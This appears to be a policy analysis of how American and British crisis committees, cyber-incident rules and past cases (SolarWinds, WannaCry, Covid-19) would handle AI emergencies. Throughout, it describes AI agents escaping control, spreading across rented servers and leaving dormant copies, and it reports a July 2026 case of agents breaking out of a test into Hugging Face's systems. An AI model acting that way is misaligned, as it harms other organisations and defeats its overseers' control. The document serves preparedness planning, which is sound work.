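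White House officials told Axios that the layers of committees slowed decisions. One senior official called the practice of passing everything up to the principals a "bottom-to-the-top approach that doesn't work" and said it was going away. The four levels in NSPM-1 may therefore describe the formal rules better than current practice.

The officials gave Syria as an example. That month Trump called for an end to sanctions on the country, and the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury told their deputies to carry out the decision. No working group had written a paper for the Deputies Committee to work on before it went to the principals.

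This kind of speed could matter in an AI emergency. In the invented Saturday from the British case, the number of machines under the agents' control doubled every six hours. A smaller staff with direct access to the president might well skip the lowest two levels of committee. If each level takes two hours, that would save four hours, in which the number of machines would have grown by almost 60 per cent.

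The comparison with Syria is limited, because Trump already knew what he wanted there and the departments only had to carry it out. In an AI emergency the cause may be unclear at first, and the president cannot give a useful order until someone finds it. If he acts on a wrong diagnosis and loses six hours, the number of machines doubles, and he has lost more time than he saved.

Axios noted that supporters of the older system have long argued that it encourages healthy debate. A Trump official replied that a president needs so much process only when his secretaries are fighting one another, and that Trump's secretaries know and like each other. Good relations help, but the disputes in an AI emergency would come mostly from the departments' different responsibilities.

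A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for illness or leave. A technical team with ten desks would need 42 people, about a quarter of a staff of 175. In a short emergency, 20 people could cover the ten desks by working twelve-hour shifts every day. They could keep this up for several days, but probably not for several weeks. All 20 would also have to understand AI models, and a staff hired mostly for its knowledge of countries and weapons is unlikely to include that many people who do.

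The Council can borrow staff from the departments, which were supposed to take on much of the work and many of the people after the cuts, but some of the likely lenders are short of staff themselves. Horizon reported in June 2026 that CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks, had lost about a third of its workforce in a year and was on its third acting director. The National Cyber Director's office had only a few dozen people, and some of those who worked on AI had recently left. The smaller Council staff therefore looks better able to get a decision carried out than to work out which decision a technical crisis requires.

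### One person in two jobs

Rubio has run the Council's staff since 1 May 2025, when he took over from Mike Waltz. He served on an interim basis for more than 16 months, until Trump made the appointment permanent in September 2026 (Martinez, 2026, *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor*). Only Henry Kissinger had previously been secretary of state and national security advisor at the same time, from 1973 to 1975.

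The two jobs conflict because a secretary of state runs a large department and travels to meet foreign governments, while a National Security Advisor is supposed to be near the president and available at any hour. Institute for Global Affairs' *Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?* (2025) raised the question of how Rubio would convene White House consultations in an immediate crisis. Former Council officials regard both posts as full-time jobs, according to Martinez. When Rubio first combined them, he was also acting head of the foreign aid agency USAID and of the National Archives, Fortune reported.

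Rubio's habits reduce the problem somewhat. KION, a Californian broadcaster, reported that he preferred not to leave Washington for more than a few days at a time and was at the White House almost every day. He also has the president's confidence, which matters a great deal because so much depends on getting the president to decide. And he can commit the State Department on the spot. If an escaped model had spread to servers in several countries, he could chair the principals' meeting and start calling foreign ministers as soon as the group had agreed what to ask for.

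Much of the technical knowledge is elsewhere, though. State has bureaus for cyberspace and for emerging threats, but most of the people who test models or defend networks work for the National Security Agency, CISA, the Commerce Department or the Energy Department's laboratories. Rubio has no authority over any of those four in either job.

Fairness is also a concern, because NSPM-1 requires the Advisor and the staff to report the principals' disagreements to the president accurately. Suppose the State Department wants to warn allies at once about a stolen model, while the Defense Department wants two days of secrecy to trace the thieves. The official responsible for setting out both arguments would also head one of the departments making them. He might present both fairly, but his colleagues would have reason to wonder whether he had. The memorandum lists the two posts as separate members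 of the Council and has no rule for what happens to the votes when one person holds both.

Because the Advisor is so busy, much depends on the deputies. One of them, Andy Baker, also had two jobs after the 2025 restructuring, when he became a deputy but remained the vice president's security adviser. He handed over the adviser post in the summer of 2026 and left the White House in August, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Michael Needham, a longtime aide to Rubio who became a deputy in May, stayed on.

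*White House national security official to depart administration* (Slattery, 2026) described Baker's exit as the latest change in a wider shake-up. In June, *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (Geo News, 2026) had reported that the changes could give Rubio tighter daily control of the staff. Deputies who share their chief's views may act faster on his behalf, but each departure also removes someone with experience of the last crisis.

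### What the June 2026 directives ask of the Council

Two presidential documents from June 2026 divide the government's work on AI security. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), dated 2 June, deals mainly with cyber defence and with government access to advanced models before release. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), from the same week, covers the use of AI by the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies.

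Horizon concluded correctly that the order gives the Council as a body no role, although the order does give the National Security Advisor a small one. The memorandum assigns the Advisor one review of a document before publication and two other tasks, rather than the several reviews Horizon described.

| Where | What the National Security Advisor does |
|---|---|
| Executive order, section 2(c) | Gives advice when CISA prepares binding cyber-defence directives for civilian agencies |
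| NSPM-11, section 3(b) | Receives a report when an agency keeps a contract with a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies |
| NSPM-11, section 5(b) | Gives advice on a planned reserve of outside AI experts |
| NSPM-11, section 5(e) | Reviews a joint strategy on managing AI risks, with its guidance, before publication |

None of these tasks belongs to the Council itself, and none concerns an emergency in progress. For example, agencies have 30 days to send in the contract reports. A set of methods for testing AI systems goes to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director rather than to the Advisor.

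The order also leaves the Advisor out of the process most likely to uncover a dangerous capability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities that need special handling, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and defense officials. If testing showed that an unreleased model could break into power stations, neither document would require anyone to tell the Council. The agency's director would very likely tell the defense secretary, who is a member, but both that report and the urgency given to the finding would depend on people's judgment at the time.

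How the order came about suggests that the Council's staff already had only a marginal role in AI policy. Horizon, drawing on press reports, describes the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary as leading figures in the response, while the Council's cyber specialists were not central to the drafting. In an emergency the president might well turn first to the people who had handled AI all year. That could work, but they do not run the Situation Room or chair the Principals Committee, so somebody would have to connect them quickly with the people who do.

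NSPM-11's definition of "AI incident response" covers preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from incidents in which an AI system's performance degrades or the system loses or leaks data, whether through malfunction or attack. No instruction in the published text uses the term. The theft of a model's weights might count as data loss. The definition fits poorly when agents break out of a test and attack another company, or when a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, because the AI system may be working well in both cases.

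The memorandum also calls for a classified annex within 90 days, or by early September 2026. The annex may contain emergency duties that are not in the public text. If it does, the agencies could have instructions that an AI company's on-call engineer does not know about.

The National Security Advisor could fill much of this gap with his existing powers. After consulting the chief of staff, he can have the Council's staff set up a Policy Coordination Committee for AI emergencies. The committee could decide in advance which test results the National Security Agency should report to the Situation Room the same day, and which specialists the duty officer should wake in an emergency.

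## The ladder for major cyber incidents

NSPM-1 has no emergency procedure, but the United States does have one for serious cyber incidents. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), usually called PPD-41, sets it out, and Barack Obama signed it on 26 July 2016. Cyber incidents are the nearest existing model for an AI emergency because they move fast, few people understand them, and most of the evidence is on private companies' machines.

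### What counts as significant

Under PPD-41, a cyber incident is an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently endangers computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. An unexploited weakness in a system can count too. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

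A separate scale turns this into six levels. The table combines wording from SecurityWeek, a trade publication, with the fuller description of the top level from CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*.

| Level | Colour | What officials expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Nothing of consequence, or nobody has confirmed the event |
| 1 | Green | An effect on public health or national security is unlikely |
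| 2 | Yellow | There may be an effect |
| 3 | Orange | A demonstrable effect is likely |
| 4 | Red | A significant effect is likely |
| 5 | Black | There is an imminent threat to essential services on a wide scale, the stability of the national government or American lives |

An incident becomes significant at level 3, as Cyber Defense Magazine explains. It moves up from level 2 when it is "likely" to do harm, rather than when it "may". That is hard to judge when the incident involves something new. If an official heard that an unfamiliar AI model was spreading between rented servers, they could honestly say only that it may do harm, and the incident would stay at level 2 until somebody knew more.

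### Who does what

Federal agencies work along three lines at the same time. If intruders lock a hospital's computers, for example, the FBI leads the **threat response**, which means investigating, collecting evidence, identifying the attackers and looking for ways to disrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads the **asset response** and helps the hospital fix the vulnerabilities and find out who else is exposed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads **intelligence support**, combining what the agencies know about the attackers. The hospital manages its own patient care, legal work and press relations. If the victim is a federal agency, that work becomes a fourth line, which the agency handles itself.

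The Cyber Response Group sits above these agencies and handles policy. It prepares options for the Deputies Committee and settles disputes referred up to it. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) names the president's cybersecurity coordinator, or an "equivalent successor", as chair. The successor clause became relevant in 2018, when the White House abolished the coordinator's post. The group's usual participants include the Commerce Department, which houses the government's civilian AI testers, so the testers already have a route into its meetings.

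A Unified Coordination Group runs the operational side of one significant incident. It forms in any of these circumstances:

- The Principals Committee, the Deputies Committee or the Cyber Response Group orders it.
- Two or more of the agencies that usually attend the Cyber Response Group ask for it.
- The incident affects an infrastructure operator on a list kept by the homeland security secretary, of companies where a cyber incident could cause regional or national catastrophe.

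The FBI and CISA can therefore start a group between them without waiting for the White House, whereas no agency can convene the National Security Council without it. The third trigger is automatic, but it depends on who the victim is. If an AI developer lost control of a model, the trigger would apply only if the developer was on the list or the model reached a company that was.

The group normally consists of the three lead agencies and whichever department oversees the affected industry. It can add companies, state governments and foreign partners. It has no powers of its own, and each agency keeps command of its people. The group dissolves once one agency can manage the remaining work, and a report on its performance should reach the Cyber Response Group within 30 days.

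### Whether the rules still stand

PPD-41 appears to still be in force, but its future is uncertain. Donald Trump's 2025 executive order started a review of emergency policies but left out PPD-41, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. The business news site PYMNTS later cited a report that the administration would review and possibly revise the directive alongside a new cyber strategy, then due in January 2026.

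The National Cyber Incident Response Plan turns the directive into working arrangements. Its final version dates from 2016, two years before Congress created CISA. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is a draft for public comment and is marked on its cover as not representing the government's final position. Comments closed on 14 February 2025. Matthews still described the 2016 plan and the draft update as the national framework in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, written after a run of technology failures in November 2026.

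Officials facing an emergency today would have a ten-year-old plan and an unfinished replacement. Both have the same basic structure, so the confusion might be small. The draft usefully separates two phases, which SecurityWeek described as a detection phase, in which officials work out whether an incident is significant, and a response phase. In an AI emergency, detection could use up most of the time available.

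### Britain's six categories

Britain numbers its scale the other way round, with 1 as the worst. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyberattacks, introduced it in 2018. The Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* lists six categories, from most to least severe: national cyber emergency, highly significant, significant, substantial, moderate and local. According to the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, only NCSC staff and law enforcement teams such as the National Crime Agency may assign a category, so a hospital or an AI company cannot declare its own emergency.

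Category 1 incidents go to COBR. ITPro's *NCSC unveils new cyber attack classification system* reproduces the original definition of Category 1 as an attack that causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, leading to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. Ministers give strategic direction through COBR while the NCSC coordinates the response across government. Category 2 incidents can also go to COBR if necessary.

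The British wording is stricter than the American. An incident can reach the American Level 3 if it is expected to cause harm, while the British Category 1 describes an attack that has already done so. The Amber Book's advice to activate COBR when in doubt partly offsets this, because officials do not have to wait for an incident to be categorised.

### SolarWinds and WannaCry by the calendar

Two well-documented cases show how long the steps take. In the first, Russian intelligence officers hid a back door in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by the Texan company SolarWinds. Customers began receiving the update in March 2020. The second, WannaCry, was ransomware that locked computers' files, demanded payment and spread by itself from machine to machine. It hit the NHS on Friday 12 May 2017.

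| Step | SolarWinds | WannaCry in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 8 December 2020: the security company FireEye announces that hackers have broken in | 12 May 2017: hospitals report locked computers |
| First emergency measure | 13 December (day 5): CISA orders civilian agencies to disconnect Orion | 12 May, 4pm: NHS England declares a major incident |
| Central coordination | 16 December (day 8): the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office announce a Unified Coordination Group | 13 May (day 1): the home secretary, Amber Rudd, chairs COBR |
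| First official statement on the culprit | 18 December (day 10): the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, blames Russia in a radio interview; on 5 January 2021 (day 28) the agencies jointly call the intrusion "likely Russian in origin" | 27 October (day 168): the security minister, Ben Wallace, points to North Korea |
| Formal attribution | 15 April (day 128): the White House names Russia's foreign intelligence service | 19 December (day 221): the Foreign Office blames North Korean hackers |

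The American group became public on 16 December, eight days after FireEye disclosed its own break-in. A harm that doubled every 24 hours would have grown 256-fold in that time. Counting from the disclosure slightly overstates how slow the response was, because FireEye traced the break-in to Orion over the following days and published the finding on the 13th. CISA issued its order that same day, under its existing powers.

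Detection took far longer. Customers had been receiving the back door for more than eight months, and although several federal agencies were among the victims, none of them raised the alarm. The government found out because a private company investigated a theft from itself and chose to disclose what it found. An AI emergency could easily start the same way, and reporting laws determine whether a developer must tell anyone.

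SolarWinds also shows that an incident can move up the American ladder without visible damage. Officials treated the intrusion as significant even though the hackers were only spying. It helped that the victims included the government. Under the annex, a "major incident" on a federal agency's network automatically counts as significant, but no such rule covers an AI company's network.

In Britain ministers met much sooner, about a day after NHS England's declaration, but still too late to affect the spread. On the Friday, Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, had registered a web address he found in WannaCry's code. The program turned out to check that address before locking a machine, and to stop if it got an answer. By the time Rudd chaired COBR, its remaining work was to get hospitals running again and tell the public what had happened.

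The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, later found that the attack had affected at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other NHS trusts in England, and estimated that the NHS had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. It also found that the NHS had never rehearsed a national cyberattack, so at first it was unclear who should lead. Some staff had to coordinate by WhatsApp because their email was down.

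The security firm IRM (2018) wrote that WannaCry ranked only as Category 2 because nobody died. COBR still met over it, so in practice an AI emergency would not need to reach the top category for ministers to convene it.

The next piece of runaway software is unlikely to contain such a convenient off switch. But Hutchins, who had no government position, found the fix by working directly with the code. A crisis committee needs a way to find such people quickly and hear from them before it makes decisions that interfere with their work.

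Attribution was slow in both cases, but the delay mostly did not affect containment. Agencies could unplug Orion without knowing who had tampered with it. Attribution may matter much more with AI. When OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face in July 2026, the quickest way to stop them would have been to end the test runs, but only someone who knew whose agents they were could have asked for that. The ten days it took Pompeo to blame Russia for SolarWinds would have been far too long.

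### Testing the ladder on AI

Much of this arrangement would carry over to an AI emergency. A shared scale lets a duty officer say "level 3" and be understood in several agencies. Naming leads in advance prevents arguments over who is in charge, which Britain would probably have during a loss of control. Companies can also join the group. The White House first invited them in March 2021, during a wave of attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software, and an AI developer's engineers could take part in the same way.

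The fit depends on the kind of emergency. The table below applies PPD-41's definitions to each kind. This is an interpretation, since the directive does not mention AI.

| Emergency | Is it a cyber incident? | What the three lines leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack carried out with AI | Yes | Getting the developer to cut the attacker off from its model |
| Theft of a powerful model | Yes, because someone has taken confidential information from a computer | Working out what the thief can now do |
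| Loss of control | Yes, once the system endangers anyone's computers or data | Explaining why the system acts as it does, and how to stop every copy |
| Discovery of a dangerous capability | Only in part | Almost everything |

In most rows, the gap in the right-hand column is that no agency is responsible for the model's behaviour. The FBI looks for a culprit, CISA protects victims and the intelligence agencies study adversaries. In July the FBI could have traced the intrusion to OpenAI and still not known whether the AI agents would start again. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre lead work on AI risks across government, and that AI companies help update CISA's instructions for responding to incidents. The June 2026 order favoured the National Security Agency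 instead and, as Horizon pointed out, gave the standards agency that houses the testing centre only a consulting role.

Either body could take on a fourth line of response, dealing with the model itself. Its staff would obtain the logs, identify which model was running and where, advise on shutting it down and check afterwards that it had stopped. A president could add this to PPD-41 by signing a revision, but finding people able to do the work would be much harder.

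A dangerous capability that has harmed nobody is the hardest case. PPD-41 allows a vulnerability to count as an incident, so if an unreleased model finds a serious flaw in the software that runs power stations, officials can treat the flaw as an incident and start warning operators. The model may find a hundred more flaws the next week, but the scale can rate that prospect only one flaw at a time. If the model's dangerous capability is in biology, there may be no vulnerable computer, in which case the directive does not apply.

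The British categories fit this case even less well, because they rank attacks and no attack has happened. Both countries could fill the gap with a separate scale for capabilities. It might rate a model by how much harm it could enable, how many people can use it, and how soon others will be able to build the same thing. These ratings would be rough, like early estimates of what a new computer worm will do.

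PPD-41 also treats the company in the middle of an incident as a victim, and federal responders generally defer to the company on when to notify other affected firms and the public. That is reasonable for a hacked bank, which has good reason to cooperate and might otherwise stop calling the FBI. But a developer whose own agents have escaped may have caused the harm as well as suffered from it, and it could gain from a few days' silence while other companies remain exposed. The directive lets agencies make a public statement when a significant federal interest calls for it, though they are still supposed to coordinate with the affected companies. Responders would need to decide early whether the developer was a victim, the source of the harm, or both.

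### CISA's staff losses

All of this relies on CISA, which would have to help every hospital, bank and water company affected by a cyber emergency. Michael LoSapio, the president's nominee to run the agency, told senators that it was "effectively the cybersecurity version of the 911 system" (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*).

CISA has lost a third of its workforce, nearly 1,000 people, since Trump returned to office (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Nick Andersen, the acting director, planned to hire about 300. In September, roughly 250 prospective recruits were waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all of them start, they will replace about a quarter of those who left. The wait is also a concern because an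 emergency that unfolds over hours leaves no time to clear a new specialist.

The White House's budget request for 2027 would shrink CISA further, removing 867 positions and leaving 2,865, according to AFCEA, a professional association for defence communications. Some of those posts are probably empty already, so fewer than 867 people would leave. Congress may also refuse the request, as it partly did when it reduced an earlier proposed cut from $495 million to around $300 million.

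*Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that CISA has already cut some of its help for outside organisations. In late August it dropped six kinds of free security assessment for infrastructure operators, which it described as redundant. James Lewis, a veteran of American cyber policy, told McKay that the agency no longer functioned. That seems too strong, since CISA can still issue binding orders to civilian departments, as it did over Orion. But he has a point about water utilities, many of which have about a dozen employees, one of whom looks after cybersecurity in his spare time. An AI-driven attack could hit hundreds of these utilities in a night, and each would need outside help.

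CISA's leadership is also unsettled. It has had no Senate-confirmed director for almost two years, and two senators plan to hold up LoSapio's nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, is leaving after clashes with other officials over AI security (Geller, 2026, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*). An acting head can run a response, but may find it harder to reach a treasury secretary.

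CISA is also missing from the White House's new AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who say the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result. If the president turned to the task force in an AI emergency, someone would have to bring in CISA separately, because PPD-41 makes it responsible for helping the victims.

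## COBR in the first weeks of Covid-19

Covid-19 is the best-documented case of COBR facing a technical problem that grew exponentially. A public inquiry under the retired judge Heather Hallett has published minutes, emails and private notes from early 2020. It heard 166 witnesses on political decision making, by the Institute for Government's count. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025) criticises both the committees and the people who ran them. Distinguishing the two criticisms matters because a badly designed committee could fail again under a different prime minister.

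### From the first meeting to the lockdown

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, convened a precautionary meeting of SAGE on 22 January 2020, according to Hallett. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extract of Minutes of the COBR Novel Coronavirus (M)(1) meeting* (2024) shows that Matt Hancock, the health secretary, chaired a meeting of ministers in COBR two days later. The minutes (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023) list two papers, a situation report on the Wuhan virus and a paper on escalation. Officials from Border Force, the Ministry of Defence and the prime minister's office attended. The meeting was prompt, taking place 59 days before the first lockdown.

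Hancock chaired COBR because his department led on pandemics, and he continued to chair it through February. Vallance noted privately in January that Hancock was "desperate to own & lead" the response. Hancock later told the Inquiry that his department had been doing things that other departments or the centre of government should do in future (page 99 of Hallett's second volume).

COBR also met on 18 February, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extract of minutes from a meeting of COBR held on 18/02/2020* confirms. Hallett concluded that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, should have chaired COBR by that date (page 100). He first chaired it on 2 March, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. From then on he made the main strategic decisions himself.

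The government's scientists at first thought infections were doubling every six or seven days. In mid-March, the modelling group that advised SAGE found that they were doubling about every three days. Vallance told MPs in July 2020 that this finding led SAGE to recommend all the remaining measures as soon as possible (quoted on the blog julesandjames, 2023). Poor data had made the error harder to spot. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* lists weak testing and surveillance among the early failings.

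The government introduced advisory measures on 16 March. On 23 March COBR decided on a lockdown, and Johnson announced it on television that evening. The full Cabinet discussed the decision only afterwards (page 107).

The advice of 16 March came exactly two weeks after Johnson's first COBR. A two-week delay multiplies infections by four or five if they double every six or seven days, and by roughly 25 (2^(14/3)) if they double every three days. Anyone who relied on the slower estimate would have thought the government had much more time than it did.

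Hallett cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, RNZ (2025) reported. That is about 23,000 deaths, a figure that *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) also gives. Assuming unchecked doubling every three days would overstate the effect of that week's delay, probably in part because people had already begun to stay at home after 16 March.

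The estimate deserves some caution, because the head of the statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about how it had presented its modelling (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry Module Reports*). Hallett also thinks restrictions in February 2020 might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary. But she rejects the criticism that ministers were wrong to impose one on 23 March (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*).

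### The committees that replaced COBR

By March officials doubted that COBR alone could "bear the weight of the whole-of-government effort" (page 102). Hallett explains that before the pandemic governments had typically used COBR and SAGE as "short-term response vehicles" for separate emergencies (paragraph 9.27). A flood may occupy a handful of departments for a week or two, but the pandemic soon raised questions about schools, wages and borders, which needed a wider group of ministers. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, recalled concerns that the wrong people were in the room, so that Johnson lacked expert policy advice. Too many groups were also having similar conversations.

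The government had no longer-term committee ready to take over from COBR (page 103). On 13 March Mark Sedwill, the cabinet secretary, advised Johnson to set up four ministerial groups, and they started three days later. Ministers then tried several arrangements before finding one that lasted.

| Forum | When it ran | Who chaired |
|---|---|---|
| COBR | Regularly from 24 January to May 2020 | Hancock, then Johnson from 2 March |
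| Four Ministerial Implementation Groups, for health, public services, the economy and international issues | 16 March to late May 2020 | The minister responsible for each subject |
| Daily 9:15 strategy meeting | March to 15 May 2020 | Johnson |
| The "Quad" of four senior ministers | From April 2020 | Dominic Raab while Johnson was ill, then Johnson |
| Covid-19 Operations Committee | 29 May 2020 to September 2022 | Usually Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister |
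| Covid-19 Strategy Committee | 4 June 2020 to September 2022 | Johnson |

Dividing the pandemic response by subject immediately caused problems, because the four groups' remits overlapped and they strayed into each other's work. They were also poor at holding departments to account, because each chair ran a department that the group was supposed to check. In March Munira Mirza, who ran the Downing Street policy unit, worried that the health department was overwhelmed. Hancock chaired the health group, so it had little opportunity to question his department's work on ventilators and protective equipment. Gove agreed that it was dangerous to let a department "mark its own homework" (page 104).

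Many of the hard questions went to Johnson anyway. Simon Ridley, the health group's secretary, recalls in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 07 November 2023* (2023) that a lot of health issues went to the 9:15 meeting instead. Vallance found it unclear how scientific advice was reaching the four groups, although he could still present it in Downing Street (paragraph 9.29). SAGE's established route to ministers through COBR had therefore lapsed within weeks of the discovery that infections were doubling twice as fast as expected.

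In May, MacNamara and Martin Reynolds, Johnson's principal private secretary, reviewed the arrangements and recommended the strategy and operations committees, which they modelled on the committees that had managed Brexit. A new Covid-19 Taskforce prepared the papers (page 105). Simon Stevens, then head of NHS England, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that COBR "fell out of use" as the place where the government made decisions.

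Hallett found the new committees more successful than the groups they replaced (page 106), but MacNamara thought their small size meant they heard fewer of the balancing arguments that other departments would have made. The Taskforce's officials also tended to advocate one course of action for ministers to approve (pages 106–107).

### Faults in the design and faults in the people

Hallett considers COBR the most appropriate body for the first decisions in a pandemic (page 99). In her summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), she judges it inadequate for a prolonged one. She is much more critical of the lead-department model, which she calls "fatally flawed" as a way of responding to Covid-19 (page 100). She gives the same reasons she gave about preparation in chapter 2 of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024).

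Scotland had a body similar to COBR, under different politicians. The Scottish Government activated this body, its Resilience Room, on 29 January 2020. Hallett thinks its coordinating role suits a shorter emergency such as flooding, and Scottish leaders also began using improvised groups to discuss strategy (pages 100–101). This suggests that some of the trouble in London came from the kind of committee rather than from the ministers in charge.

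Northern Ireland struggled to staff its crisis hub. It had trained more than 800 civil servants for crisis work in case Britain left the EU without a deal, but on 17 March, the day after the decision to activate its crisis arrangements, only one person had volunteered to run the central hub. The hub did not open until 26 March (page 101).

Using smaller forums also sidelined the Cabinet. Sedwill had to remind Johnson to involve it while options were still open, although Johnson insisted that it took numerous key decisions (pages 107–108). Hallett accepts that a fast crisis may leave no time for a full debate, but she thinks proper Cabinet discussion might have led to earlier action and more thought for vulnerable people (page 110). For example, the mostly male group around Johnson gave little consideration to how lockdowns would affect victims of domestic abuse.

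Hallett's findings about individuals are harsher. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports that she found a "toxic and chaotic" culture under Johnson and his chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, which made it harder to give good advice and make good decisions. In a second article, Markson reports that she criticised Hancock for giving unjustified assurances about his department's ability to cope. Chris Wormald, the department's top official, did not correct them. Hallett also blamed both Johnson's optimism that the virus would come to nothing and his attention to other priorities.

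The failures by people and the failures of design fall at somewhat different times. Hallett calls February 2020 a "lost month", and people seem mostly to blame for it. COBR was meeting, SAGE was advising, and nothing prevented Johnson from taking over from Hancock, the default chair under the rules. The confusion between mid-March and late May owed more to design, because Johnson was by then fully engaged but still had no suitable committee. Johnson moved towards this view, first describing the structures in writing as "effective, strong and resilient", then telling the Inquiry in person that they were "all too diffuse" (page 102).

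### What has changed since

The Cabinet Office included much of the remedy in the Amber Book in April 2025, seven months before Hallett's second report. On 25 March the UK government (2026) broadly agreed with her 19 recommendations. In a future pandemic, it plans to follow the Amber Book's usual handover from COBR to strategy and operations committees, with support from a Cabinet Office taskforce. Officials have drafted an operational plan for each catastrophic risk, setting out who decides what. In autumn 2025 they tested parts of the pandemic taskforce in a national exercise, Exercise Pegasus. The government aims to publish the lessons this winter.

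The government has also promised formal arrangements to cover for a prime minister who cannot do the job. It had none when Johnson went into hospital in April 2020. In an AI emergency that lasted hours, a long flight with a poor connection could also leave a prime minister unable to do the job.

The Cabinet Office has also reorganised its crisis staff. It split its old Civil Contingencies Secretariat into a resilience team and the COBR Unit, a change that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 22 June 2023* (2023) covers. It has since reunited the two in the COBR Directorate.

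These changes deal with the main design fault, the lack of anything to follow COBR. They are not binding, since each prime minister will still choose the committees. It is unclear whether any of the new plans covers AI, which the government treats as a chronic risk.

### How far the lesson carries over to AI

In early 2020 British scientists could study public data on the outbreaks in China and Italy for weeks before the lockdown. In an AI emergency, the only useful data may be a few hours of logs held by one company. If the company's engineers told COBR that their escaped agents were doubling every six hours, when the real figure was three, the error would be proportionally about the same as the one over Covid-19's doubling time. But COBR would have no foreign outbreak to check the estimate against, and the error would do its damage before ministers met again.

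Cloud companies could provide a separate count of affected machines if officials knew to ask. COBR's first information picture should include an estimated doubling time and its source.

An AI emergency would raise much the same problem of departments checking their own work, since the lead department might be defending an earlier judgement that the model was safe. Alex Thomas, the Inquiry's expert witness on government, advised that such committees generally work better when chaired by a senior minister from outside the department concerned (page 104). A Cabinet Office minister would therefore be a better chair than the minister for AI.

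COBR met promptly in January 2020, but the government then made poor use of the time, which shows that meeting early is not enough. In an AI emergency, ministers could use their first meeting to agree on what would trigger action. For instance, they could decide that once a certain number of machines were affected, officials would ask cloud companies to cut those machines off without waiting for another meeting.

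Ministers should also find it easier to act in some AI emergencies. They had good reason to hesitate over a lockdown, which confines tens of millions of people to their homes. Cutting off a few hundred rented servers usually harms far fewer people, and the companies can often reverse it the same day, so officials could reasonably do it on weaker evidence. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks use all day would be a harder decision, closer to the one COBR faced on 23 March.

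COBR's weakness in long crises would matter less at first, because the most dangerous part of an AI emergency might be over in days. It could matter more afterwards, for example during a search for dormant copies of an escaped model. In 2020, 74 days passed between the launch of the four ministerial groups and the first meeting of the Operations Committee. Somebody would have to take charge of the search sooner than that.

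## The American response to AI incidents in 2026

The US government dealt with three AI incidents in 2026, and no single office handled them all. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability worried Treasury officials. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In December, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some widely used encryption. The July break-in was the clearest emergency because agents were already inside another company's systems. The other two incidents were discoveries of a dangerous capability, which left officials more time to respond.

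### Mythos and the banks

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called in the chief executives of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, according to Horizon. He described the model's abilities as a "step function change", meaning a sudden jump. In the run-up to the model's release, he and Vice President JD Vance had also questioned the heads of big AI and technology companies about the security of their models.

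It is unclear how long Anthropic had known what Mythos could do before it told anyone in government. Once the announcement came, the first step took less than a day. The Treasury is responsible for helping to secure the financial sector, so Bessent could call the banks without waiting for a White House committee to meet.

Bessent's meeting covered only one sector. Hospitals and water companies deal with other departments, and Horizon describes no similar meeting for them. However, Bessent reportedly pushed for faster action across critical infrastructure, which went well beyond his department's usual business.

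The wider response then moved to the White House. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, joined Bessent in meetings with Anthropic and reportedly favoured a voluntary approach. The executive order of 2 June, issued a month or two after the announcement, adopted that approach. David Sacks, who had been Trump's first AI "czar", reportedly stepped in to delay an earlier version.

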